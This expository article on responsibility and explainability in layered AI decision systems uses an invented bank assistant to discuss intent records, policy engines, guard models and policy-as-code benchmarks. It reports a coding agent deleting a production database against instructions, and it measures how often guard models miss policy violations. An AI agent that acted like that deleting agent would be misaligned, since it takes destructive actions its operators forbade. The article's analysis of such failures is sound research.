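# Responsibility and explainability in layered AI decision systems

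## How a layered AI system reaches a decision

In a layered AI decision system, a decision passes through several components, each acting on what earlier ones produced. A component is any part of the system with its own input and output, such as a language model, a program that applies written rules, or a filter that blocks certain text. Companies and public bodies use these systems for many tasks, including answering customers and screening applications.

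Two jobs in these systems matter most to the person affected by a decision. Intent interpretation means turning a request into a statement of what the person wants and which facts matter. Policy judgement means deciding whether and how the rules or values that govern the system apply to the case. A designer can give either job to one component or spread it over several, and the choice affects who is responsible for a wrong decision and whether anyone can explain it. Responsibility lies with the people and organisations that build, configure and use the components, not with the components themselves.

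### A refused request

Suppose a customer writes to a bank's assistant, "I lost my job, can you move this month's $620 payment?" This bank is invented, but The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) describes British banks as ahead of their European rivals in trialling AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, for customer-facing work. In the invented bank, four components handle the message.

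| Component | Receives | Passes on | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter, a language model | The customer's message | A record: payment deferral, $620, no documents attached | The bank's digital team, on a model rented from an outside provider |
| Policy engine, a program that applies written rules to structured facts and gives the same answer each time | The record | "Decline", with a rule number | The credit-risk team, which writes the rules |
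| Reply writer, a language model | The outcome and the rule number | A draft message | The customer-service team, on the same rented model |
| Guard, a separate model that judges whether an input, output or action complies with a policy | The draft | "Pass", and the message goes out | A software vendor, with settings chosen by the bank's compliance team |

The rule requires supporting documents for any deferral above $500. The customer attached none, so the policy engine declines the request. The reply writer receives only the outcome and a rule number, and it writes a polite refusal that mentions "current policy". The guard checks the draft against the bank's standards for customer messages, which forbid misleading or abusive text, and approves it. The customer learns that the payment is still due on its original date, but not that a letter from the former employer might have changed the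 decision.

The system dropped the job loss at the first step because the record has no field for it. Whoever designed the record left unemployment out for every customer, quite possibly without thinking about it, and no one at the bank decided that it was irrelevant in this customer's case.

The bank could instead have put its deferral rules and messaging standards into the instructions of a single language model, which would take the customer's message and produce a reply. One team and one supplier would own the whole system. The model might produce the same refusal. It might also ask for the missing letter, since its input would include both the job loss and the document rule. But the bank would have no record of the steps between message and reply, so it could not check whether the $500 rule produced the refusal.

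This single-model version is an example of concentrated placement, in which one component makes the interpretation or the policy judgement for the whole system. In distributed placement, several components each make part of that judgement.

### Four designs

Interpretation and policy judgement can happen in different parts of the system, and a designer can concentrate or distribute each one independently. This gives four designs, shown here for the bank.

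| | Policy judgement concentrated | Policy judgement distributed |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpretation concentrated** | One model reads the message, applies the rules and replies. Or one interpreter feeds one policy engine, and a fixed template delivers the result. | One interpreter fills in the record. A policy engine applies the deferral rule and a guard applies the messaging standards. |
| **Interpretation distributed** | One component classifies the request, another extracts the amount, another looks for signs of hardship. One policy engine decides. | Several components read the message, and several rule checks and guards act on what they produce. |

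The system that refused the customer spreads policy judgement across several of its four components, but only one, the interpreter, reads the customer's words. If it misreads them, the mistake affects every component downstream. The number of components is therefore a poor guide to where judgements are made.

The cell where both jobs are concentrated also includes two different systems. One is a single model that does both jobs and leaves no intermediate record. The other pairs an interpreter with a policy engine, each doing one whole job, so an engineer can read what passed between them.

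### Senses of responsibility

"Who is responsible for the refusal?" has several correct answers because "responsible" has several meanings. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish four of them: causal responsibility, role responsibility, moral responsibility and legal liability.

Causal responsibility means being a cause of an event, though not necessarily the main one. Porter and colleagues borrow a test from legal theory: a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the event. In the bank, three conditions suffice for the policy engine to return a decline. The record gives the amount as $620, the rule sets the limit at $500, and the record lists no documents. If any one of these were missing, the other two would not suffice. So the interpreter's output, the choice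 of limit and the missing paperwork are all causes of the decline. The guard's "pass" is not a cause of the decline, because the guard runs afterwards, but it is a cause of the refusal reaching the customer. The causes therefore depend on which event someone is asking about, which is why Porter and colleagues distinguish a machine's outputs from human decisions, and both from their consequences.

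Responsibility by role covers the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a position. On this account, an AI system can have tasks but not duties, because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion for different reasons, such as a lack of consciousness or understanding, and the conclusion is more widely shared than any one reason. The interpreter therefore has the task of filling in a record, while the digital team has the duty, if anyone does, to make sure the record is fit for its purpose. Porter and colleagues add that a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. If the bank told one employee to review several hundred refusals an hour, it would be assigning a responsibility that nobody could carry out.

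To be morally responsible for a result, an actor must have caused it and been able to foresee it and to choose otherwise. To be blameworthy, the actor must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of a reasonable standard of care for others. A credit manager who set the $500 limit knowing that newly unemployed people often wait weeks for paperwork might meet all of these conditions. An engineer who loaded the rule into the policy engine without knowing whom it would affect might meet only the causal condition.

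Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and it arises only after a harm has occurred. In a negligence claim, for instance, the customer would have to show that the bank owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm of the kind the duty exists to prevent. In Porter and colleagues' scheme, causal responsibility is necessary for both liability and moral responsibility, but it is not sufficient for either.

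People who don't distinguish these senses of responsibility tend to blame whoever was closest to the harm. In 2018 an Uber vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver, who had been negligent, pleaded guilty to endangerment and was the only one held criminally liable. Prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit, although investigators had documented engineering failures. Writers on the subject call a person in this position a "liability sink", or a "moral crumple zone" when the burden is blame. The bank's equivalent is the contact-centre employee who takes the customer's angry call and probably had less influence over the refusal than anyone else involved.

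### Accountability

Accountability is narrower than responsibility, and it needs a second party. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined it as a relation between an actor and a forum, which is a person or body entitled to question the actor and judge what they did. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their actions, and may face consequences. For the bank's head of credit, the forum might be an internal risk committee. For the bank itself, it might be a regulator, a court or an ombudsman.

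Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition should include consequences, since reporting and debate might seem enough. Bovens included them because the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from volunteering information. He avoided the word "sanction" because ombudsmen in many countries have no formal power to punish but still obtain redress for people. He also argued that transparency alone is not accountability. If the bank published its $500 rule on its website, everyone could read it, but publishing it would not oblige the bank to answer to any particular body.

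Bovens was writing about European government, and AI researchers have adopted his definition. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 peer-reviewed studies bearing on accountability in language-model applications. They found that the actor–forum relation was the dominant framing among studies that explicitly define accountability, though they did not count how many use it. They group the documents that actors can use to give an account into four layers: model origin, application logic, human oversight, and governance and redress.

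These are layers of answerability, and they do not match the components that process a message. At the bank, the outside provider would answer through the documents that describe its model and the tests it ran. The digital team would answer through application logs and the reasons it recorded for its design, and the bank as a company through its policies, allocation of roles and audit trails. The human oversight layer is empty, because no employee sees the refusal before it goes out. This is a problem for the bank and also for the framework, because Chaturvedi and colleagues assume that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it. They acknowledge that systems which act on their own break this assumption.

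The review synthesizes its framework from the literature and does not validate it in use. That literature is uneven. The review scored 28 of the 122 studies as high quality and 23 as purely conceptual, and it found that researchers address enforcement and redress least often. The review is more useful as a guide to who holds which documents than as evidence that holding them leads to better decisions.

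### Explanation

The bank could correctly explain why each of the four components turned its input into its output and still not explain why the customer was refused. The interpreter produced the label "payment deferral" because the customer asked to move a payment. The policy engine returned a decline because $620 exceeds $500 and the record listed no documents. The reply writer turned the decline into polite prose, and the guard found nothing forbidden in it. These explanations omit that the system has no step for requesting a missing document and that the record has no place for a job loss. Both are facts about how the components fit together, and the refusal depended on at least the first.

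An explanation should also be faithful, meaning that it names what produced the output and not just a plausible reason. The policy engine's rule number is a faithful explanation of that engine's step, since an engineer can remove the rule, rerun the same record and see the outcome change. If the bank used a single model and asked it why it refused, the model could cite the $500 rule even if the rule had played no part.

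What counts as a good explanation depends on who is asking:

- The customer needs the reason that made the difference, what would change the answer, and where to contest it. "Send us a letter from your employer" is worth more here than any account of the interpreter.
- An engineer needs the execution trace, the record of what each component received, produced and passed on, in enough detail to find the step that went wrong and reproduce it.
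- A regulator needs to know whether the rule was lawful and whether the bank applied it consistently, who approved it, and what testing the bank did before customers met it.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the United Kingdom, treats the move between such audiences as a kind of translation. Its guidance *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, now under review after a change in the law, gives everyone along the decision-making pipeline a part in producing the explanation, from the product manager to the employee who uses the output. An organisation that buys its AI system remains primarily responsible for ensuring that the system can produce an explanation for the person affected. If an off-the-shelf product cannot do this, the ICO suggests that the buyer may need another model alongside it. This adds a component to the system,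 and someone has to check that its explanations are faithful.

### A named person without an explanation, a full log without an owner

Accountability does not guarantee explainability, because Bovens's definition obliges actors to explain only their own conduct. A bank executive can tell a regulator why the bank adopted the single-model assistant, what tests the executive demanded and what complaints came in afterwards, even if the executive can't explain why the model refused this customer. The regulator can then judge whether it was reasonable to use a system whose refusals nobody can explain.

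British financial regulation already appears to make managers answerable for AI systems before they can explain them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises the conduct of financial firms, and its senior managers regime makes named individuals answerable for parts of a firm's business. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. How much those managers must understand is less clear. BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA for guidance on this by the end of 2026.

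In the reverse case, a decision has a complete log but no owner. Suppose the bank with the four-component system keeps a perfect execution trace, and someone asks who decided that the assistant should refuse customers without documents instead of requesting them. The digital team built an interpreter that fills in the record correctly. The credit-risk team wrote the $500 rule, perhaps for branch staff who would have asked for the letter in person. Customer service required polite replies, and the reply was polite. Compliance set the guard to catch misleading messages, and this one was not misleading. Each team can account for its own component, but requesting missing documents was not part of any component. This is an instance of what political theorists call the problem of many hands. The log is little help because it records what happened, and no one ever decided to leave that step out.

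The bank must still answer to the regulator, but there may be no individual there whose job covered the whole decision. The FCA has written no new AI rules that might fill this gap. It applies its existing rules, including the senior managers regime, according to a briefing by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

An outside supplier makes the gap harder to close. The bank can rewrite its own $500 rule in an afternoon, but it has no authority over the company that supplies the interpreting model. It can choose another model, negotiate better contract terms, or rely on whatever duties the law places on the provider. Chaturvedi and colleagues judge that accountability most often fails in practice at this boundary between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on its own authority. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly sets out expectations for technology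 providers and social media platforms as well as for financial firms.

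## The component that interprets the request

The policy engine that declined the bank customer's request could use only the information in the interpreter's record. An interpreter therefore determines much of the outcome before any rule applies, although few people looking at a diagram of the system would say it makes the decision.

### From a sentence to a record

An interpreter's simplest output is a label from a fixed list. Engineers can train a classifier on past messages that people have labelled, or give a language model the list and instruct it to return one entry. A fuller record adds fields, such as an amount or a date, which the model fills in from the text. A structured intent describes a goal and its details. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes a format with a goal, parameters and preferences. For example, a request for a regulatory summary would specify the dataset, the file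 format, the deadline and a cost limit of $5.

| Form | What the customer's message becomes | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Payment deferral | The amount, the month, the job loss |
| Fields | Payment deferral, $620, no documents | The month, the job loss |
| Structured intent | Goal: postpone a payment. Parameters: $620, this month. Context: reports losing job | Whether the customer was applying or only asking |

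An ordinary program can check the form of any of these, such as whether the amount is a number or the label is on the list, but not whether the record matches what the customer meant.

The last row of the table matters more than it may seem. "Can you move this month's payment?" might be an application for a deferral or a question about what the bank can do for someone who has lost a job. The bank's rule is to refuse an application without documents, but a question should get a description of the options, including the rule about documents. If the record has room for only one label, the interpreter has to choose between two ordinary readings, and that choice determines which reply the customer gets.

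### What later components cannot recover

Information theory limits how far later components can make up for an omission. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, use this limit to argue against basing numerical decisions on language models, because a written description leaves out much of the data. The same limit applies when a few fields stand in for a text. Let D be the customer's message, T the record made from it, and Y the output of a later component that sees only T. Then I(D;Y) ≤ I(D;T), so Y cannot carry more information about the message than the record does.

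Whether the record is good enough depends on what information later components need. The bank's record shows whether the amount exceeds $500 but not why the customer can't pay. Vandeventer and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for questions that a description leaves open. Suppose a question has m possible answers and the description leaves η bits of uncertainty about the answer, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Any model working from the description will be wrong with probability at least (η − 1)/log₂(m − 1).

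If customers ask for deferrals for eight equally common reasons, and the record mentions none of them, three bits remain. The formula gives 2/log₂7, or about 71%. The real error rate is higher still, at 87.5%, because a guess is right one time in eight. A more capable model downstream would do no better, since nothing about the model appears in the formula. (For yes-or-no questions the formula breaks down, because log₂1 is zero, but a component without the relevant fact still has to guess.)

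Choosing the fields is therefore close to writing policy. Leaving out job loss has the same effect on the engine's decisions as a rule that job loss never matters. At the bank, the digital team made that choice, and the credit-risk team, which owns the rules, may never have seen it.

The limit applies only if later components rely entirely on the record. The bank could send the original message with the record, but then another component would also have to interpret the message.

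### Correct citations for wrong readings

Suppose the bank receives 10,000 requests, the interpreter reads 95% of them correctly, and the policy engine never misapplies a rule. The engine then decides 500 requests using incorrect records, though it correctly cites the rule it applied each time. For example, if the interpreter records $260 as $620, the engine applies the $500 rule and declines a request that needed no documents. An auditor who checks only the engine's log will find 10,000 correct applications of the rules. At most 500 outcomes are wrong, because some misreadings, such as $620 for $610, don't change the decision.

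The average can also hide who gets the errors. If 1,000 of these customers write in a second language and the interpreter reads 80% of their messages correctly, 200 of the 500 misreadings fall on a tenth of the customers, and the digital team could still truthfully report 95% accuracy.

Now suppose that three components each interpret the raw message independently, with the same 95% accuracy. All three are right in 0.95³, or 85.7%, of cases, so at least one misreads about 1,426 requests in 10,000. In all but one or two of these, another component reads the request correctly, and the two may take conflicting actions. One could log an application and start the time limit for a decision while another sends the customer a list of options.

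Disagreement is useful if something in the system checks for it. A program that compared the three readings would flag nearly all of the 1,426 requests, and a majority vote would leave at most about 73 misread. With a single interpreter, the bank would have only one reading and nothing to compare it with. But these figures assume that the components make errors independently, which is optimistic, especially for components that run on the same rented model and probably misread the same messages. If they always failed together, only 5% of requests would contain a misreading, but comparing the readings might reveal none of them.

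### Recording an intent before acting on it

Two designs published in 2026 turn intent into an object that people can inspect before the system acts, but "intent" means something different in each. In Chernov's design, an intent is what a user wants to achieve. In McCann's *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), it is an action that a program proposes to take, written as a data value with four parts: action, target, parameters and context.

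A program in McCann's language can propose an action, such as sending an email or issuing a refund, but cannot carry it out itself. A separate checker allows the proposal, denies it or escalates it to a person. The system records each decision in a ledger before carrying out any action, and every entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint that depends on the previous entry, so later tampering is detectable. McCann proved that within this model no action can happen without a decision and a ledger entry, using software that verifies each step of the proof. The working version matched the formal specification on more than 70,000 random inputs.

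McCann then simulated an agent handling 200 refund requests. The agent produced 847 intents, of which the checker allowed 423, denied 312 and escalated 112. Replaying the same intents showed that raising the refund limit from $500 to $1,000 would have allowed 89 of the denied ones. Replay is valuable for accountability because whoever set the limit can see what a different limit would have done.

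The guarantees apply only after the agent has produced an intent. If the agent mistakes a complaint about a late parcel for a refund request, it proposes a well-formed refund within the limit, the checker allows it, and the ledger records it accurately. McCann acknowledges that the system enforces whatever policy it has, right or wrong, and that a harmful plan can pass if each of its actions is authorised. The simulation counted how many intents the policy allowed, but not how many matched what the customers had asked for.

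Chernov's record, called a decision artifact, is meant to cover more of the path from request to action. By definition, it includes the intent and its parameters, the policy versions, the context, the options considered and the reasons for rejecting those not chosen. Chernov tested a prototype on published rule sets for software infrastructure, and it agreed with the published verdict in all 42 cases that its rule format could express. The artifact also provided answers to all six questions that Chernov thought an auditor would ask, such as what else the system had considered and whether the decision could be reproduced, while an ordinary approval log provided answers to two. The comparison somewhat favours the artifact, because such a log is designed to hold only one proposal and one verdict.

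None of the six questions is about whether the intent matched what the requester meant. The prototype could not have helped answer that question, because it stores only an identifier for the intent, without parameters or preferences, and no context. Its test cases were structured data, so the evaluation did not cover reading free text.

The easiest way for the bank to improve both designs would be to keep the customer's message next to the record. An employee who sees only "payment deferral, $620, no documents" has no reason to suspect that anything was left out. An employee who also sees the customer's original sentence is likely to notice that the record omits the job loss.

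### A language model that only writes the explanation

Another approach keeps the language model out of the decision. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes such a system for security teams that watch company networks for intruders. An alert goes off when one machine attempts more than 25 logins in ten seconds. A neural network compresses the recent activity around that machine into 64 numbers. A decision policy trained by reinforcement learning uses these numbers to choose one of five steps, such as examining the firewall or giving a verdict. A language model then writes an explanation for the analyst, and a second one checks that the proposed action cites enough evidence. A person must approve anything irreversible.

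The system caught 87% of the staged attacks in eight days of recorded traffic held back from training, and 91% of the events it flagged were staged attacks. Encoding the network and choosing a step took 0.09 seconds. Writing the explanation took 3.78 seconds, more than half of the total.

Vandeventer and colleagues cite this as a deployed test of the division of labour they recommend. David Wild is an author of both papers. The researchers ran the whole system on a university computing cluster, using traffic recorded years earlier at Los Alamos National Laboratory, so it did not protect a working network. They did not test a version in which a language model made the decisions, so their results show that a structured policy can do this job well, but not that a language model would do it worse. The results also show little about requests in ordinary language, because the inputs were login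 records.

The design also makes decisions hard to explain. The system logs the state of the network, the action and the evidence cited, but an analyst can't read the 64 numbers on which the choice depended. The language model that writes the explanation took no part in the decision, so it can report the logged evidence accurately and still be unable to explain why that evidence led to that action rather than another.

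### A readable step in the middle

The components of a 2018 eye-scan system shared a map that was much easier to read. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes the system, which came from researchers at the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The first network turned a three-dimensional scan of the retina into a map with 15 kinds of label, covering healthy tissue, signs of disease and flaws in the image. The second network received only the map and recommended one of four levels of urgency for referral.

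The system made the wrong referral for 5.5% of 997 patients. The two best of eight human experts, working from the same scans, were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%. A single network trained to go straight from scan to referral also had an error rate of 5.5%, so using the map did not reduce accuracy here, and clinicians could inspect it.

The researchers then tried scans from another manufacturer's machine, and the referral error rate rose to 46.6%. The first network had mistaken the unfamiliar appearance of the tissue for extra layers of retina. The second network, which issued the referrals, was not at fault. The researchers retrained only the first network, adding 152 scans from the new machine, and the error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 of 116 patients.

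Later work has built on the two-stage design. *iERM* describes a system that maps the tissue first and then grades a membrane on the surface of the retina. The system outperformed a direct classifier on the developers' own data and on two outside datasets. Yim, Chopra and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting conversion to wet age-related macular degeneration using deep learning*, combined a model that used tissue maps with one that used the scans themselves. The scans supply information that the maps omit, but the part of the prediction that comes directly from them has no readable intermediate step.

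The Moorfields system has also had a trial in community eye care, reported in *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease* (2025). The randomised part compared ways of referring patients to hospital, and a linked study assessed the AI's accuracy. The trial therefore did not use randomisation to test whether patients do better with the AI system.

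### When the list of intents is too short

De Fauw and colleagues conceded that a map with one label per point may leave out information that some diagnoses need, and suggested adding labels or measurements for conditions such as glaucoma. The same objection applies to any fixed set of intents, because its designers have to guess in advance what will matter. A single model that reads the whole message can also use details nobody planned for, such as the customer's job loss.

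*Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD* (Rothaus, Grün and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI system's advice on eye injections with specialists' decisions. The system received only the latest scan, while the specialists also had the full clinical context, which can include earlier scans, eyesight measurements and notes. Where the two disagree, the system may have read the scan correctly but lacked other information that the decision depended on.

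The interpreter could pass on several readings, with a level of confidence for each. De Fauw and colleagues did something similar by training five copies of the first network and giving the second network all five maps. The maps agreed where the image was clear and differed where it was ambiguous. They differed sharply on images from the unfamiliar scanner, which could have served as a warning. The bank's interpreter might likewise pass on "application, 60%; question, 40%". The uncertainty matters here because the two readings lead to different replies, so the system should find out more before it refuses anything.

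Sharma and Shah (2026) propose a general version of this in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*. In their architecture, the clarity of the intent contributes to a confidence value that determines whether the system proceeds, retries, hands over to a person or stops. They report no experiments and leave the detailed rules for combining the evidence to a later document. The bank would also have to check that readings marked 60% are right about 60% of the time, because Vandeventer and colleagues point to research in which language models systematically overstated their confidence. If no label or field covers job loss, the interpretation will omit it whatever the confidence level.

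The other option is to ask the customer: "You want to postpone this month's $620 payment and have no documents to attach. Is that right?" The customer can then correct the amount or offer the letter. If customers caught four in five of the 500 misreadings, 100 would remain, but the 9,500 people whose messages the interpreter had read correctly would also have to answer an extra question.

Four in five is a guess, but the bank could measure the real figure with a test modelled on *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* (Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues, 2024). In that study, 30 optometrists saw matched sets of cases with no AI output, with an AI diagnosis, or with a diagnosis and a tissue map. The bank could give people messages with known misreadings and vary how much of the record they see.

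Customers can't correct a field that the question never mentions, and people in a hurry tend to press "yes". Adding "Is there anything else we should know?" would let customers mention the job loss, but some component or employee would then have to interpret the free text. Confirmation also makes it easier to blame the customer. Someone who agreed to an incomplete record may hear later that they approved it, although the bank chose what the record left out.

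## Policy judgement inside the model or in a separate component

Suppose the interpreter reads the customer's message correctly and records an application to defer $620, with no documents attached. Some component still has to apply the bank's rule to those facts. In the four-component system, the policy engine does this. The single-model assistant does it while writing its reply. The bank could also give the written rule to a guard model, which would judge each proposed decision. All three designs might refuse this customer, but they differ in who can change the rule and what the bank can show someone who asks about the refusal.

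### Policy and mechanism

Software engineers separated rules from the programs that carry them out long before language models existed. In 1975, Roy Levin and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described the principle in a paper on Hydra, an experimental operating system. Hydra's core contained the mechanism for switching the processor from one program to another, while programs outside the core set the policy, such as priorities and time limits. People could therefore change how the machine divided processor time without rewriting the core.

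Access control, the part of computer security concerned with who may read or change what, also separates deciding whether to allow a request from enforcing that decision. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an enforcement point intercepts every request for a protected resource and passes it to a decision point. The decision point looks up the relevant policies in a separate store and returns "grant" or "deny", and the enforcement point then allows or blocks the request.

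If the bank's assistant could also grant deferrals, by calling a function that moves the payment date, the policy engine would be the decision point. The enforcement point would be a check inside the function that blocks the change unless the engine has approved it. The bank needs both. Without the check, the language model could move the date after the engine had declined the deferral, or without consulting the engine at all.

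A policy in a prompt has the same weakness, which is why Baracaldo calls this approach "Pretty Please" enforcement. One model reads the rule, decides whether it applies and then acts, with no separate check to block the action if the decision is wrong. Baracaldo's example is a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Ordinary database permissions would have blocked the deletion regardless of the agent's decision. Baracaldo does not object to using prompts as guidance, and accepts that some policies, such as "don't flatter the user", are too vague for any deterministic check.

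### Where the bank could put the $500 rule

| Place | Who writes the rule, and who can change it | Record of a decision | Explanation the record supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main model's training | Whoever trains the model, usually the provider; a change means more training | Message and reply, perhaps with the model's stated reasoning | What the model did and what reason it gave |
| The main model's prompt | The digital team, or anyone else who can edit the prompt | The same, plus the prompt in force | Which rule the model had in front of it, but not whether it used the rule |
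| A guard that reads a written policy | Credit-risk or compliance staff, in ordinary language | Policy text, the item judged, the verdict and the guard's stated reasoning | Which text the guard received, and a reason that may not be faithful |
| A policy engine | Credit-risk staff decide and an engineer writes the code; anyone authorised to publish a new version can change it | Facts received, rule number and version, verdict | Which rule and facts produced the verdict, and what would have changed it |

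Training suits policies that hardly vary between customers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that the company's main reasoning models learn its safety policies directly, which it calls deliberative alignment. The bank could train its deferral rule into a model in a similar way, but raising the limit to $700 would take another round of training, and only testing could show whether the model still applied the old limit. Editing a rule in a prompt takes a minute, but an employee editing the same prompt to fix the tone of the replies can also change the bank's credit policy, possibly by accident.

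OpenAI has released a guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, that takes a policy written by the developer and the content to judge. It reasons through the policy in writing, which the developer can read, and returns a verdict. Older safety classifiers instead learn from thousands of examples that people have labelled according to a policy, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the bank's compliance staff could edit a paragraph of the policy and see the effect on the next case. OpenAI leaves it to developers to decide what to do with a verdict, so the bank would still have to build the enforcement point.

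This flexibility has drawbacks. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a guard reasoning from the policy text. Reasoning is also slow and needs a lot of computing power. For some product launches, an internal version of this guard has used as much as 16% of the company's total.

A policy engine needs the rule as code. Cedar, a policy language that Amazon Web Services has released as open source, could express the bank's rule like this:

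```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"defer_payment", resource)
when { context.amount > 500 && context.documents == 0 };
```

The engine receives a structured request and denies the deferral because 620 is more than 500 and the number of documents is zero. An engineer can change the number of documents to one and run the request again, and the engine no longer denies the deferral. This is how the bank could know that a letter would have changed the decision.

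Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests. A rule such as "never decline before asking for the missing documents", which would have helped this customer, depends on what has already happened in the conversation. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that neither prompts nor ordinary access restrictions can enforce rules of this kind. To enforce one with Cedar, the bank would need another program to track the conversation and give Cedar a fact such as "documents requested: no". Cedar's decision would then depend on that program too.

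Putting rules in code also makes it easier to control who changes them. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes keeping thresholds inside the governed policy, so that raising one can require approval from a higher authority, and recording the policy version with each decision. If someone raised the bank's limit in March, an auditor could tell which limit applied to a refusal in February and who had approved the change. The bank could control and record changes to its prompts in the same way, but it would still not know whether the model had followed them.

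### Guards against prompts in PolicyGym

Researchers can test whether a separate guard applies a policy more reliably than the main model. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset for this purpose called PolicyGym. In each episode, an agent receives a request and proposes to use a software tool, for instance to transfer money. The policy might limit each transfer to $500, or allow users to open only their own records. Every violation in the test involves a permitted tool, so a guard has to check the amount, the record or the circumstances and can't rely on a memorised list of banned tools.

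The main test has 535 threat episodes, in which the request leads towards a violation, and 535 benign ones. Its scenarios are "in-domain", meaning new but from the same groups as those used for training. With no policy, the agent executed violations in 98.5% of threat episodes. This result is unsurprising, and less informative than the others, because the researchers built the test cases from the actions of an agent that could not see the policy.

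| What applied the policy | Threat episodes with a violation | Benign requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself, Claude Sonnet 5, with the policy in its prompt | 14.77% | 8.79% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as guard, untrained | 10.47% | 5.23% |
| Clef-Flash as guard, untrained | 13.46% | 12.15% |
| Phi-4 as guard, untrained | 14.95% | 28.41% |
| GPT-6-luna as guard, untrained | 16.64% | 15.14% |
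| Qwen3-14B as guard, untrained | 19.63% | 3.55% |
| PolicyGuard-4B, a guard trained on other policy data | 32.52% | 2.80% |
| Qwen3-14B as guard, after ten rounds of training | 8.22% | 7.48% |

"Untrained" means not trained on PolicyGym's cases. Of those five guards, only Haiku 4.5 beat the prompted agent on both measures. Clef-Flash stopped slightly more violations than the agent but rejected more legitimate requests, and the other three let more violations through. On a second test, which used scenarios from groups absent from the training data, even Haiku let through more violations than the agent, 14.47% against 13.16%. Putting the policy in a separate component therefore seems to help little by itself. The trained guard did better than the agent on both measures in both tests.

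The table is not a clean comparison of designs, though, because the models differ in size and Shang and colleagues did not adjust the guards to reject the same share of benign requests. The prompted agent could also revise its plans after noticing a problem, while the guards could only judge a fixed list of proposed actions. The cleanest comparison is between Qwen3-14B before and after training. Training cut violations by more than half but doubled wrongful rejections.

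Training changed how readily the guard blocked actions, among other things. The guard could respond at five levels, from "pass" through "verify" to "block", and in the main test only "block" stopped an action. Before training, Qwen3-14B already flagged 96.67% of violating actions at "verify" or above, and training raised this only to 96.84%. When "verify" also counted as a block, the trained guard still missed fewer violations and wrongly blocked fewer actions than the untrained one. But a bank with enough employees to review the "verify" cases might get good results from the untrained guard.

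A more basic limitation is that a program could have enforced every rule in PolicyGym. Shang and colleagues wrote executable checks for the rules and used them to build the dataset, but did not compare the guards with them. For a $500 transfer limit, a bank would have little reason to accept a guard that fails in 8% of attempts when it could use a line of code. The researchers reply that organisations often have policies only as text, which is a fair reason to want a good guard. But the rules that stay as text tend to be vaguer than a transfer limit, and the researchers did not test vague rules.

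### How much policy can become code

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules for three kinds of agent: an airline assistant, an in-car voice assistant and a medical records assistant. After setting aside statements that were not really rules for the agent, it judges that ordinary code could enforce 93 of the remaining 126, or 74%. Nearly all of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the person who wants to cancel it.

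The medical-records agent was the hardest case. The original benchmark had no policy rules for it, so the researchers used language models to generate 88. They judged 57 in scope and 34 enforceable in code, and they coded 23 of the 34. Of the other 11, one was already in place and ten needed medical knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for different drugs. With the full policy in its prompt but no coded checks, an agent using GPT-5 broke at least one of the 23 coded rules in 23% of 300 ordinary tasks. Adding the checks reduced violations of those rules to zero.

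The zero is guaranteed by design, since the checks reject every action that breaks one of the 23 rules. The checks also made the agent more useful, raising the measured share of tasks completed correctly from 59% to 67%. Hong and colleagues suggest that an error message naming the broken rule lets the agent correct itself and try again. The bank's assistant might benefit in the same way if "decline: no documents" went back to a model that could ask for them.

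The rules that were hard to express in code concerned tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. Under one airline rule, the agent could not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. Deciding what counts as asking takes judgement. Hong and colleagues point out that a designer could block the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation". A program can enforce that rule perfectly, but it differs from the original because a customer who asks for "my money back" would not be offered compensation.

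### Missed violations or rules that are too strict

Hong's team wrote its checks by hand. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) automated this work for the same 88-rule policy. One language model translated the policy into Cedar rules. A conventional program then checked the rules for errors and contradictions, and other language models judged whether they matched the original text. The researchers, who work at the company Sondera, replayed recorded runs of the medical agent through the rules. The Cedar rules blocked 167 (55.7%) of the 300 ordinary runs that had passed Hong's checks.

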